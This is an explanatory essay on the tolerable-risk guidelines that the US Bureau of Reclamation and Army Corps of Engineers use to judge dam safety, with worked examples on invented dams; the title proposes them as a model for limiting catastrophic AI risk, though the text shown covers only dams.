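# Tolerable-risk guidelines for US federal dams, compared with cost-benefit tests and as a model for limiting catastrophic AI risk

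## How federal dams came to be judged by risk

The US Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation together own about a thousand dams. The Corps runs much of the country's flood control and river navigation, and Reclamation stores and delivers water in the western states. Engineers may find water seeping through a dam's foundation, or learn that a valley can produce a bigger flood than the dam was designed for. A repair can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Without it, the dam will very probably stand for decades, but a failure could kill hundreds of people.

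Since the late 1990s the Bureau of Reclamation has mainly justified dam repairs on the grounds that the risk to people downstream is too high, and the Army Corps of Engineers has done the same since about 2006. Repairs can also be justified because a dam falls short of current engineering standards, or because the repair is worth more than it costs. Both agencies estimate how likely a dam is to fail in a given year and how many people the failure would kill, and they compare the estimates with numerical guidelines, usually called tolerable-risk guidelines. A tolerable risk is one that people accept for the sake of a benefit, on condition that someone watches it and reduces it where practicable. Whether such guidelines could also cap the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI depends a good deal on how they work for dams, where engineers have used them for nearly thirty years.

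### Building to a standard

Under the older method, engineers chose an extreme flood and an extreme earthquake, at the upper end of what they thought reasonably probable, and designed the dam to survive them. They did not estimate the chance of failure. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Guidelines for Achieving Public Protection in Dam Safety Decisionmaking* (2003) notes that civil engineers generally regard a dam that can withstand such loads as acceptably safe.

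This standards-based approach is sensible for designing a new dam but much less useful to an agency that already has hundreds of old ones. According to slides by Halpin (2026), the Corps had more than 675 dams in about 2009, most of them earthen and ageing. Many old dams cannot meet a modern standard at a reasonable cost. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams called it "simply impracticable" to make them as safe as a well-built new one, in a passage that appears in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011). An engineer who checks a large portfolio against the standard may therefore end up with a long list of dams that fall short and no way to tell which to fix first, because a slightly undersized spillway above a few farms and a leaking foundation above a town are both listed as deficiencies.

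Hazard classes didn't help much either. In the late 1970s a dam counted as "high hazard" whether its failure might kill a handful of people or several thousand, and agencies treated both kinds alike.

By 2003, Reclamation also complained that even the strictest design standard leaves some chance of failure, and that designing for the extreme case can make milder cases worse. For example, enlarging a spillway to pass the probable maximum flood (roughly, the largest flood engineers think the site could produce) may increase the risk to the public in smaller floods, presumably because the bigger spillway lets more water through. Reclamation still kept its design standards. Its engineers use risk estimates to decide which dams need work and what sort, and then use the standards to make sure the work is sound.

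### Teton Dam and the Act of 1978

The failure of a new dam, Teton Dam in southeast Idaho, changed federal practice. Reclamation began building it in 1972 for flood control, hydropower, irrigation and drinking water. According to the case study *Teton Dam (Idaho, 1976)*, the earth embankment stood 305 feet high and was essentially complete by November 1975. On June 3, 1976, while the reservoir was filling for the first time, staff noticed two small, clear seeps at the downstream foot of the dam. Two days later the dam collapsed, causing around $400 million in damage.

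The failure resulted from a design decision. Tests before construction had shown that the fractured rock under the dam would absorb a great deal of grout, the cement mixture that engineers pump into cracks to seal them. To save grout, the designers decided fairly late to dig out much of the broken upper rock and fill the trenches with compacted soil. This put easily eroded soil directly against open cracks. The trench walls were also so steep that the soil tended to arch between them, hanging partly on the walls instead of pressing down firmly. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), nobody saw the danger immediately because the new trenches looked much like the cutoff trenches that the agency's engineers had built many times before. The dam was designed for extreme events, but it failed on its first filling, without a great flood or earthquake, through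 a process that its designers had not thought through.

Eleven people died. *Dams Sector* (US Department of Homeland Security, 2011) attributes six of the deaths to drowning, three to heart failure and two to gunshots, one accidental and one self-inflicted. The flood damaged or destroyed more than 3,700 houses and put about 25,000 people at risk, so the death toll could have been far worse. Ten of the eleven dead had received a warning. Deaths from dam failure are hard to estimate partly because they depend on how much warning people get and what they do with it, as well as on the flood itself.

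At a House hearing that August, Congressman Leo Ryan of California called the collapse "one of the most colossal and dramatic failures in our national history". The Bureau of Reclamation's history *The Teton Basin Project* records that it was the first collapse of a Reclamation dam in almost 75 years. Until then, Reclamation had examined its dams periodically and asked Congress separately for money to modify particular dams. After Teton and several other dam failures in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act of 1978, which authorizes the Secretary of the Interior to make "such modifications as he determines to be reasonably required".

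The sentence sets no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't require a repair to pay for itself, so the Secretary, and in practice Reclamation, must judge what "reasonably" means. A year later, a committee of federal agencies commissioned by the President issued the first *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety*. The committee urged agencies to research risk-based methods, especially for floods, earthquakes and the potential for dam failure, but considered these methods new and in need of further work.

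### The basic terms, on an invented dam

Judging a dam by risk requires a few terms, which are easier to follow with an example. The dam and all its numbers are made up.

A *failure mode* is a chain of events that could lead to an uncontrolled release of the reservoir. Reclamation's engineers describe each one in words before they put any numbers on it. In one of their examples, water seeps through fractured granite under the left end of a dam. When the reservoir rises high enough, the flow scours soil from the base of the embankment and carries it off through the cracks, leaving cavities. The cavities join up, attempts to intervene fail, and the crest collapses.

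Suppose that in any year the invented dam's reservoir has a 0.1 chance of reaching the critical level. If it does, there is a 0.04 chance that erosion starts, then a 0.5 chance that it continues, and then a 0.1 chance that people fail to stop it before the dam breaches. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of the whole chain is their product: 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 a year. This is the *annualized failure probability* of that failure mode. For the dam as a whole, engineers usually add up the probabilities of its failure modes. If there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a huge flood overtops and destroys the dam, the total is 0.00021 a year.

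For comparison, Reclamation's 365 dams and dikes had operated for about 10,300 dam-years by the time Teton Dam failed, with one failure. That is a failure rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per dam per year.

The *annualized life loss* is the expected number of deaths per year. For each failure mode, engineers multiply the yearly probability by the estimated deaths, and then they sum the results:

$$\text{annualized life loss} = \sum_i (\text{failure probability})_i \times (\text{deaths})_i$$

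If the erosion failure would kill 50 people and the flood failure 200, this comes to 0.0002 × 50 + 0.00001 × 200 = 0.012 deaths a year, or an average of about one death every 83 years. But in almost every year nobody would die, and in a very rare year 50 or 200 people would.

*Individual risk* is the yearly chance that the person most exposed to the hazard dies from it. Someone who is always at home right below the invented dam, and who would certainly die if it failed, has an individual risk of 0.00021. A neighbour who spends half the time elsewhere has half that risk. *Societal risk* is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. Judging it means considering the probability of an accident together with the number of deaths, for example a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a single flood from this dam kills 200 people. Moving more families into the valley raises the societal risk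 but does not change the first resident's individual risk.

The remaining terms come from economics. The *value of a statistical life* is the dollar value agencies place on preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value would be $10 million. Under a *net-benefit test*, a measure is justified if its benefits in money exceed its costs.

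Suppose a $40 million repair would remove all the risk from the invented dam. At $10 million per death, preventing 0.012 deaths a year is worth $120,000 a year. If either failure would also destroy $300 million of property, the repair prevents another $63,000 a year in expected losses. The benefits total $183,000 a year, but $40 million at 3% interest costs $1.2 million a year, so the repair fails the net-benefit test. Yet the dam lies above both of Reclamation's thresholds (a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of failure and 0.001 expected deaths a year), so the agency would see growing justification to act. The two approaches would agree if the repair were much cheaper or the town much larger.

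### From British reactors to American dams

The idea of setting limits on such numbers came largely from Britain's nuclear power industry. Work at the UK Atomic Energy Authority in the 1960s led to the "Farmer curve", which limited how often a plant might release radioactive iodine. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator of workplace safety, later developed this approach into a general framework. It proposed that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of workers should bear for a long part of their working lives. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", it set the limit at 1 in 10,000.

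The British regulator drew the framework as an inverted triangle with three bands. The wide top band contains risks that nobody may run except in extraordinary circumstances. The narrow bottom band contains risks so small that reducing them further is pointless unless it is easy. Between them is the tolerable region, where people put up with a risk for the sake of its benefits. There the regulator expects whoever creates the risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". This middle band made the most difference for dams. Under the old approach a dam either met the standard or didn't, but in the tolerable region an owner can admit that a dam might kill people and still have grounds to keep it running.

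None of this was developed for dams, but the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter from a manual it shares with the Corps, credits the British framework as the basis for much of today's dam-safety guidance worldwide. British Columbia Hydro and the Australian committee were early adopters, and the committee published a societal risk curve for dams in 1994.

Reclamation began using quantitative risk analysis in the mid-1990s to better understand the weaknesses of its dams and to set priorities that would achieve the "greatest reduction in public risk for the money expended". It therefore considered cost from the start, but did not require each repair to pass a cost test. It issued interim guidelines on April 4, 1997. When it replaced them on June 15, 2003, it changed little except the terminology, and noted that the industry still had no commonly accepted standard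 for acceptable risk. It revised the guidelines more fully in 2011.

The Corps moved to risk-based decisions later, though it had already funded research on the subject. Stedinger, Heath and Thompson (1996) demonstrated quantitative risk assessment for dams under the Corps' research program, with a notice at the front that the views expressed were not Corps policy. The levee failures in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 prompted the change, and in 2006 the Corps made risk to life a key input to all its dam and levee safety decisions. By November 2010 the regulation for its dam-safety program, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *ER 1110-2-1156* (2010), included a chapter on tolerable risk guidelines. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Safety of Dams* (2014) updated that regulation on March 31, 2014.

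In 2015 the federal dam agencies agreed on joint guidelines for risk management, which set out common principles but let each agency apply them in its own way. Reclamation's latest revision of its own guidelines, from December 2022, keeps the basic values of 2011. It also asks teams to consider incidents like the one at the Oroville Dam spillway in California in February 2017, but sets no numerical limit for such incidents. The Oroville incident fell outside the usual definition of a failure because the dam did not breach, but more than 180,000 people had to evacuate and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) tells designers to hold life safety paramount and to use the tolerable risk guidelines as their decision goal.

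### Why Reclamation avoided the word "tolerable"

The Corps adopted the British term "tolerable risk", but the Bureau of Reclamation did not. Reclamation explained in 2011 that it had chosen the title *Guidelines for Achieving Public Protection in Dam Safety Decisionmaking*, rather than something like "tolerable risk criteria", to focus on managing risk instead of tolerating it.

Reclamation speaks of "increasing justification" to reduce or better understand a risk above the guideline, and of "decreasing justification" below it. It chose this wording partly because it doubted that anyone could draw a hard line between tolerable and intolerable risks using approximate estimates. Different teams produce the estimates by different methods, often relying on expert judgment. Reclamation also regarded risk as only one factor in a decision.

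As others replaced the people who had written the guidelines, Reclamation's staff came to treat them as nearly absolute, despite their careful wording. They recommended action if a dam's average estimate lay above the line and did not if it lay below, and they set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. Reclamation criticized this habit in its 2011 revision and began to require a written argument to support each decision.

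### Owners judging their own dams

Both agencies apply these guidelines to dams that they own. The Bureau of Reclamation said in 2022 that it owned 360 storage dams and dikes whose failure could endanger life, and that it set its guidelines specifically for those dams and its own mission. It makes no claim about what level of risk society should accept. The US Army Corps of Engineers' regulation, *Safety of Dams* (2011), likewise instructs the agency's own staff. Its stated purpose is to ensure that responsible Corps officials maintain a strong dam safety program.

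The guidelines are internal policy and do not bind private parties. An agency that finds one of its dams above the guideline must fund the repair from a public budget, restrict the reservoir and lose some of its benefits, or explain in writing why the repair can wait. The agency is not fined merely because a dam exceeds the guideline. Reclamation allows a dam to remain above it for the time being if its engineers can make a well-founded case against further action.

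The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses non-federal hydropower projects, has its own risk guidelines, and its *Introduction to Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2020) applies them to the dams it regulates. The Corps and Reclamation judge whether their own dams need repairs and would pay for the work themselves, whereas FERC judges dams whose repairs a separate owner would pay for.

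## Reclamation's limits on failure probability and expected deaths

The Bureau of Reclamation checks each dam's risk against a line on an *f-N chart*. The vertical axis gives the yearly probability of failure, and the horizontal axis gives the number of people the failure would kill. Both scales are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. Engineers plot one point for each failure mode and a separate marker for the whole dam. The further the marker lies above the line, the stronger the justification for spending money on the dam.

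For failures that would kill up to 10 people, the line is flat at a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. Between 10 and 1,000 deaths it slopes downwards, so that probability times deaths always comes to 0.001 expected deaths a year. From 1,000 deaths on it is flat again, at 1 in a million a year. If $N$ is the number of deaths, the height of the line is

$$f(N) = \begin{cases} 10^{-4} & \text{if } N \le 10 \\ 10^{-3}/N & \text{if } 10 < N < 1000 \\ 10^{-6} & \text{if } N \ge 1000 \end{cases}$$

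The Bureau of Reclamation gave the line this shape in December 2022. Reclamation's *Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) showed the limits on failure probability and expected deaths as two separate lines that crossed, and each continued past the point where it had any effect. For a failure that would kill 100 people, the chart still showed the failure-probability limit of 1 in 10,000, although the limit on expected deaths already required a probability of no more than 1 in 100,000. Readers inside and outside the agency kept confusing the two limits, so Reclamation removed the redundant parts of the lines.

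### One in 10,000 a year

Reclamation's current argument for the limit of 1 in 10,000 compares the risk from the dam with the risk from all other causes of death. In 2019, 2,854,838 US residents died out of a population of about 328 million, so the average resident's chance of dying that year was about 0.009, or 90 times the limit. Living below a dam at the limit would raise a person's yearly risk of death by only about 1 percent of that average, even if the person were certain to die if the dam failed.

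The comparison is less reassuring for young people, because most deaths occur among the old. A ten-year-old's yearly risk of dying is far below 0.009, so the same dam raises it by a much larger proportion. In its 2011 rationale, the Bureau of Reclamation plotted death rates by age and claimed only that 1 in 10,000 was below the rate for every age group. On the other hand, dam-break floods have typically killed only a few percent of the people in the flooded area.

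The death rate also doesn't explain why the limit is exactly 1 in 10,000, since 1 in 5,000 would also be small next to 0.009. The reasons for the exact figure are mostly in the 2011 rationale. The British regulator had already chosen it for members of the public, and Australian and Canadian dam organizations had followed. It was also close to the rate at which dams had failed, at Reclamation and elsewhere. J. L. Von Thun's 1985 compilation of US failures gave an overall rate of 1.4 in 10,000 per dam per year. G. A. Hatem's, from the same year, gave 2.6 in 10,000, or 1.1 in 10,000 for dams that had survived their first five years. By 1998, newer studies put the rate for such dams at about 0.8 in 10,000. Reclamation wanted each of its dams to be safer than the average dam had been before modern safety programs began. It did not set a lower limit because costs rise dramatically with each tenfold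 reduction, and at some point the extra safety is too small to matter.

The limit applies to each dam separately, and Reclamation has about 360. If every dam were exactly at the limit, the agency should expect a failure about once every 28 years. That seems high for an agency that has already had Teton Dam fail, but in 2011 Reclamation said it was comfortable with the overall risk as long as each dam's annual failure probability stayed below 1 in 10,000. Many dams are well below the limit, so the true expected rate could be quite different.

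The Bureau of Reclamation limits the chance that a dam fails, whereas the British limit applies to the chance that a particular person dies. Reclamation's engineers therefore avoid the "potentially complex and unsettling task", in the words of the 2011 rationale, of working out who is most at risk. The limit on failure also reflects Reclamation's interests as an owner. In its 2003 guidelines, Reclamation warned that an uncontrolled release would damage public trust and might lead the public to demand severe and costly constraints on its projects. Only releases that could kill someone count towards the limit. If a rockfill dam lets a large flow through without breaching or endangering anybody, engineers leave that event out.

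### A stricter limit for populated valleys

The two limits are equivalent for a dam whose failure would kill 10 people, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10 deaths is 0.001 expected deaths. For higher death tolls, the limit on expected deaths is stricter. The failure probability should be below 1 in 100,000 if failure would kill 100 people, and below 1 in 500,000 if it would kill 500.

In 2011 the Bureau of Reclamation justified this by pointing to society's attitude to large accidents. More than 100 people may die on US highways in a single day without most of the public ever hearing about any of them, while 100 deaths in one airliner crash are international news. Reclamation also noted that 0.001 was generally consistent with the figures other dam safety organizations used.

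The 2022 guidelines instead explain the slope in terms of the individual resident's protection. Everyone downstream gets the basic protection of 1 in 10,000, and residents get more when a failure would kill many of them at once. The Bureau of Reclamation adds that the exact slope and its starting point of 10 deaths matter less than the principle that dams whose failure could kill many people should meet a higher standard.

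So the newer explanation supports having a slope, but not any particular one. A line that started at 5 deaths or at 50 would fit the principle equally well. For the actual number, Reclamation still relies on the agreement among dam organizations that it cited in 2011. The individual explanation also gives someone who lives below a dam with 99 equally exposed neighbours ten times the protection of someone with no neighbours below the dam, which is odd because the loss to each person would be the same.

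### The floor at one in a million

If the sloping part of the limit line continued, a dam that could kill 10,000 people would need a failure probability below 1 in 10 million. Reclamation stops lowering the limit at 1 in a million, and its reasons have changed.

In 2011 the Bureau of Reclamation was concerned that nobody could estimate such small numbers. The 2003 version of the life-loss limit had no floor, so engineers had to extrapolate floods and earthquakes far beyond the range where the results meant much. Despite extraordinary effort, their estimates remained very uncertain. The Bureau concluded that predictions of events rarer than about 1 in a million a year were extremely uncertain. Even so, it refused to set a flat threshold below which nobody need consider reducing the risk. It also refused to set a maximum number of deaths, which might have forced it to decommission extremely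 valuable projects.

Instead it marked off a box in the lower right corner of the chart, for failures with a probability below 1 in a million that would kill more than 1,000 people. For dams in the box, engineers and decision-makers had to confer more closely and consider less numerical questions, such as whether the dam had several lines of defence or depended on a single feature, and whether there were reasonable and prudent things left to do.

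In 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation removed the box from its risk chart and drew the flat line at a failure probability of 1 in a million a year. It now argues that once a dam is near that line, understanding or reducing the risk further becomes uneconomic, and that without a floor, such dams would compete for money with dams that are far more likely to fail and easier to fix. Very large dams aren't entirely exempt, because Reclamation now expects its teams to look for practicable improvements everywhere on the chart, and more so as the potential deaths increase. But a dam with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing 10,000 people still sits on the line, even though its 0.01 expected deaths a year are ten times the limit for smaller disasters.

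### An example dam with three failure modes

To place a dam on the chart, engineers multiply the probabilities along each failure mode's chain of events $E_1, E_2, \ldots, E_n$, where $E_1$ is usually a load such as a flood or an earthquake:

$$P(E_1 E_2 \ldots E_n) = P(E_1) \times P(E_2 \mid E_1) \times \cdots \times P(E_n \mid E_{n-1} \ldots E_2 E_1)$$

If the load can vary in strength, they divide it into ranges, work through the chain for each range and add the results. They then add the totals for all the failure modes to get the dam's failure probability and annualized life loss.

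A second invented dam is an old embankment above a small town. It could fail because water erodes it from within, a flood overtops it, or an earthquake shakes it apart. Moderate shaking has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would destroy the dam with probability 0.0005, while severe shaking has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and would destroy it with probability 0.015. Multiplying each pair gives 0.0000005 and 0.0000015, so the yearly probability of failure from earthquakes is 0.000002. Engineers work out the other two failure modes in the same way, mostly using their own judgment to estimate how the dam would respond.

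| Failure mode | Probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Height of the line at that number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | 0.00005 | 40 | 0.0020 | 0.000025 |
| Overtopping | 0.00001 | 150 | 0.0015 | 0.0000067 |
| Earthquake | 0.000002 | 300 | 0.0006 | 0.0000033 |
| Whole dam | 0.000062 | | 0.0041 | |

The dam's total failure probability is 0.000062 a year, or about 1 in 16,000, which is below the limit of 1 in 10,000. Its annualized life loss is 0.0041 deaths a year, about four times the limit of 0.001. If only a few people lived downstream, the same dam would meet both limits.

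The sum for failure probability is approximate because it double-counts cases in which two failure modes occur together. The error is negligible here, about one part in 100,000 if the failure modes are independent, but it can be serious when they share a cause. Suppose an earthquake with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would have a 0.8 probability of cracking the embankment and the same probability of breaking the spillway gates. Adding the two failure modes gives a yearly failure probability of 1.6 in 1,000, which is higher than the probability of the earthquake itself. In such cases engineers have to calculate the chance that at least one failure mode occurs.

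The last row of the table has no number of deaths. Dividing the expected deaths (0.0041) by the failure probability (0.000062) gives an average of 66 deaths per failure, but no failure of this dam would kill 66 people. The Bureau of Reclamation no longer uses this average, which it says is not informative because a dam "cannot fail in an 'average' manner". The position of the marker for the whole dam depends only on its failure probability and expected deaths.

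Reclamation compares a dam's total failure probability with the limit because the total can exceed it even when every failure mode is below it. For example, if three failure modes would each kill 5 people and each had a probability of 0.00005, each would be at half the limit of 0.0001, but their total would be 0.00015.

The breakdown also helps to choose a repair. Completely stopping the internal erosion would bring the invented dam down to 0.0021 expected deaths a year, which is still too high. Preventing overtopping as well would leave only the earthquake's 0.0006, which is below the limit. But an old rule of thumb at Reclamation is that a repaired dam should be at or below a tenth of the limit, so that the agency doesn't have to return in a few years if more people move into the valley or new data raise the estimates of flood size. To reach that level, 0.0001, the invented dam would need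 work against earthquakes too.

The Bureau of Reclamation will accept a smaller reduction in risk if the extra safety costs too much. In 2011 it said that stopping "may be appropriate" if, for example, a further tenfold reduction in risk would require more than ten times the money. In the 2022 version of the example, the cost only has to more than double. This change suggests that the agency is now more willing to spend the money on another dam instead.

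### The dam safety case

The Bureau of Reclamation does not have to repair the hypothetical dam just because the estimate of 0.0041 exceeds the limit of 0.001. Reclamation says its limits are "merely lines on a drawing" when taken out of context, and that nobody can distinguish an estimate slightly above a limit from one slightly below it. In 2011 it described the estimates as "little more than index values", useful mainly for comparing dams.

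A recommendation therefore needs a *dam safety case*, a written argument that reconciles the estimates with the dam's design, construction, condition and performance. It covers the engineering facts, the probabilities and how far to trust them. Reclamation wants evidence for the estimates beyond the estimates themselves. A good case can justify work on a dam below the line, or delaying work on one above it.

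For the invented dam, a team might write that the embankment has no filter to stop soil from washing out, but that the seepage has been clear and steady for fifty years. It might add that the erosion estimate depends heavily on two old boreholes. The team could then sensibly recommend drilling more holes before designing a repair. If the seepage had been increasing every year, the team could justify a much stronger recommendation with the same 0.0041.

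Reclamation distinguishes *uncertainty* from *confidence*. Uncertainty is the width of the range an estimate might fall in. Confidence is high if new information is unlikely to change the conclusion. Suppose the expected deaths for the invented dam could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.02. The range is wide, but all of it is above the limit, so a team could be confident that the risk is too high. A narrower range, from 0.0007 to 0.002, could give less confidence because it includes the limit. Reclamation moves on to reducing the risk when both risk and confidence are high, but studies the dam first when confidence is low.

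Reclamation learned some of this from its own mistakes. Its earlier guidelines had a second, higher threshold for expected deaths, above which "expedited" action was justified. In several cases the estimate crossed that threshold but fell significantly when engineers looked more closely, so Reclamation abolished the category in 2011. Later, some staff took the error bands on the chart for objective scientific information because a spreadsheet produced them automatically. They hesitated to change the bands even when they did not match what the team knew. Since 2022, teams have had to choose the bands themselves and defend their choice.

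Reclamation also asks the technical team for a definite proposal rather than a balanced summary, because the team proposes the decision and managers accept or reject it. The agency's standing directive, *Dam Safety Program* (2004), makes the regional director, the chief of the Dam Safety Office and the local area manager jointly responsible. It sets no numerical limit. It requires that any option for reducing risk be one that the agency can "reasonably" accomplish and that "significantly" reduces the risk, and it leaves these managers to decide what both words mean. According to the *Reclamation Manual Release Log*, the agency was planning a further directive on expedited decisions in November 2025.

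### Five priority ratings

After the team has made its case for whether the dam needs work, it rates the dam's urgency from 1 to 5. The rating helps Reclamation decide which dams to work on first. Reclamation used to rank them by their risk estimates alone.

For each rating, the worked examples that accompany the Bureau of Reclamation's *Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) include a sample dam whose main danger is a flood flowing over the top. The table lists these dams beside the 2022 descriptions of the ratings. A 100-year flood has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year.

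| Rating | Typical circumstances | Flood that would threaten the sample dam |
|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | Extremely high risk, high confidence, and direct evidence of a condition that could lead to failure | 100-year |
| 2, urgent | Very high risk and high confidence, but no direct evidence of advanced damage | 1,000-year |
| 3, high | Relatively high risk and moderate to high confidence, with no clear sign of a failure under way | 5,000-year |
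| 4, moderate | Risk near the line from several failure modes, or a higher risk with low confidence | 40,000-year |
| 5, low | Relatively low risk and high confidence | 100,000-year |

The dam with rating 1 was in danger because its spillway walls had bent and its gates could hardly open. The rating depends on the floods, the number of people downstream and the type of danger. Reclamation generally worries more about a dam that might fail on an ordinary day than about one that would fail only in a major earthquake, and more about a single bad failure mode than about several small ones that add up.

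One of the worked examples, adapted from actual risk reports, is a dam that received a 2 rather than the top rating, even though its estimated risk was far above the limits. It is a 125-foot embankment on soft silt and clay in a region with some of the most severe earthquakes that any Reclamation dam faces. The team's best estimates were a failure probability of 0.0011 a year, 11 times the limit, and 0.11 expected deaths a year, 110 times the limit. Most of the risk came from the possibility that an earthquake would make the crest settle so far that water could flow over it, killing about 140 people. Even with the team's lowest figure for every probability and every death toll, the total is about 0.0011 expected deaths a year, still just above the limit.

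The invented dam would probably be rated 3 or 4, depending on how much the team trusts its erosion estimate. It exceeds only the limit on expected deaths, and in that situation the Bureau of Reclamation says temporary measures, such as keeping the reservoir lower until the repair, may be less urgent. Both the rating and the urgency would change if muddy water appeared at the foot of the dam, a sign that soil was washing out. In its 2003 guidelines, Reclamation told managers to act on credible evidence of a developing failure "regardless of any risk estimates", and such direct evidence still points to a rating of 1.

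### What the numbers may not justify

The Bureau of Reclamation may add features to a standard design if the estimated risk is high. But it forbids designers to use risk estimates to save money by leaving out standard features, even if the dam would still be within the risk limits without them. It calls this a misuse of risk analysis. A low risk estimate alone doesn't justify departing from the design standards, which requires practical reasons and formal written approval.

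This protects against errors in the estimates. A filter that seems to contribute nothing may protect against a failure mode the team hasn't thought of, like the one that destroyed Teton Dam. For the same reason, Reclamation wants new dams to be comfortably below the line under a range of conditions, and doesn't allow designers to pick a point on the chart and design the dam to match it.

The line is also of little use while a dam is under construction. The crest may be temporarily lower and the spillway blocked, and a yearly probability means little for a danger that lasts three weeks. Reclamation chooses these risks itself, and it can always reduce them by giving up some of the reservoir's benefits for a while. A team therefore can't reject a safety measure during construction by arguing that the estimated risk is below the guidelines.

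Reclamation says it is not deciding what risk society should accept, what chance of failure is tolerable, or how much public disruption is permissible. It says it only wants transparent decisions and consistent protection across its own dams. But it could hardly have chosen a limit of 1 in 10,000 without some view of what is tolerable, and it expresses such a view when it argues that the limit adds only a little to the average person's risk of death. The disclaimer is more convincing as a statement about scope, because Reclamation chose these numbers for existing dams that Congress expects it to keep running and has not argued that they would suit anything else.

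## The Corps' four guidelines and its societal risk line

The US Army Corps of Engineers uses nearly the same numerical limits as Reclamation but treats a risk above them more seriously. Reclamation sees "increasing justification" to act on such a risk. In its 2014 regulation, the Corps calls it unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. A dam whose risk is below the limits may still not meet the Corps' guidelines, because there are four of them and the limits cover only part of the first.

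### The rules in force

The numerical limits are in Chapter 5 of the March 2014 regulation, ER 1110-2-1156. The Corps was still relying on that regulation in February 2026, when its *Spillway Inspection Instructions* (2026) supplemented the regulation's inspection requirements.

The four guidelines appear by name in Appendix C of the October 2022 bulletin on risk-informed design, which covers levees as well as dams. That version was due to expire on October 20, 2024. The US Army Corps of Engineers issued Revision 1 on August 8, 2025, and lists it as active. When the revision expires, the Corps intends to write its policy into the regulation. Until then, both the 2014 regulation and the revised bulletin apply.

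### Four guidelines, mostly without numbers

The US Army Corps of Engineers has a guideline for each of the four conditions in the British definition of tolerable risk, which it adopted. Society must be willing to live with the risk to get certain benefits, nobody may treat the risk as negligible, the owner must manage it properly, and the owner must keep reducing it where practicable.

Under the first guideline, *understanding the risk*, the Corps judges whether the risks are commensurate with the benefits. It first considers whether it needs more information or studies. It then compares the estimated risk to life with one limit for the person most at risk and another for society, allowing for uncertainty, especially when an estimate is close to a limit. After that, it considers economic losses and discusses harm to nature and historic sites in words. Meeting both limits normally satisfies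 only the part of the first guideline that concerns risk to life.

The second guideline is *building risk awareness*. The Corps checks whether the people downstream, and the public body that operates the dam or levee, have the best available information about the risk and how it may change. This guideline applies however low the estimated risk is. The British framework has a bottom band for risks too small to need attention, but in 2014 the Corps ruled that no such band applies to its dams.

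The third guideline, *fulfilling daily responsibilities*, covers inspections, instruments, maintenance and a tested emergency plan. It can affect the choice of design. Some designs depend on relief wells, which let water out from under an embankment before the pressure gets too high. For these designs, the US Army Corps of Engineers wants the design team to consider whether the operator can keep the wells working for the life of the project.

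The fourth guideline, *actions to reduce risk*, covers whether anyone could reasonably do more, what it would cost and how much it would help. Morrill-Winter, Lutz and Applegate (2020) warn Corps planners, in the training slides *Life Safety Risk Assessments in FRM Planning Studies*, that a team can't reject an option as impracticable merely because it is unpopular.

Suppose the Corps owned the hypothetical embankment dam above a small town and had repaired it until expected deaths fell to 0.0001 a year, a tenth of the limit. If the townspeople had never seen a flood map and nobody had tested the emergency plan, the dam would still not meet the second and third guidelines.

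The same approach can also work in a dam's favour. In 2022 the US Army Corps of Engineers said that it can consider a risk tolerable if the Corps is "making progress towards risk management recommendations", and that a risk is unacceptable if nothing is happening. On that wording, a dam above the limit could count as tolerable if a repair was under way, while an identical dam with no work under way would not. This is a reasonable way to judge an agency's conduct, but the risk to residents is the same below both dams.

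The first guideline raises a similar difficulty about whose view counts. It depends on what society is willing to live with, but the Corps judges this from the perspective of the federal interest, and explicitly not from that of an individual or a community. It asks the people at risk for their view mainly when a dam meets the limit for society but not the limit for the person most at risk. In that case, the Corps tries to identify these people, checks whether they really would die, and considers whether they think the benefits are worth the risk.

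### The person most at risk

The Corps limits the yearly chance of death for the most exposed person, or group of people in one place, to 1 in 10,000. Unlike Reclamation, it has to estimate how often that person is at home, how much warning they would get and whether the flood would kill them. In 2014 the Corps told its engineers to repeat the check below every smaller dike around the reservoir, because the most exposed person may not live below the main dam.

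The invented embankment has a failure probability of 0.000062 a year. Someone who lives just below it, is at home 70 percent of the time and has an even chance of surviving the flood faces an individual risk of 0.000062 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.000022. The risk would be at most 0.000062 even for someone who never left home and was certain to die in the flood, so the dam meets the limit for anyone living below it.

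In general, nobody's risk of dying in a dam failure can exceed the probability that the dam fails, so Reclamation's limit on that probability also protects the person most at risk. The 2014 regulation includes both Reclamation's limit and the individual one, which is redundant for any dam that meets Reclamation's. The 2022 appendix lists only the individual and societal limits. Under the appendix alone, a dam with a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing could pass the individual test if its nearest neighbour were at home less than half the time.

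### A levee that saves lives and adds a risk

The limits apply only to *incremental risk*, the risk from the failure of the dam or levee itself. The manual shared by the Bureau of Reclamation and the Corps describes four ways people can be flooded. A dam can breach before water reaches the top, breach because water flows over the top, or release water because a part breaks or someone operates it wrongly. These three add to the incremental risk. The fourth creates *non-breach risk*, where the dam holds but the valley floods because the spillway has to release more water than the river channel can carry.

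To find the incremental deaths from a given flood, engineers subtract the deaths that would occur if the dam held from those that would occur if it broke. If an extreme flood would kill 30 people through spillway releases alone and 150 if the dam also breached, the incremental figure is 120. The 40, 150 and 300 deaths for the invented embankment are also incremental.

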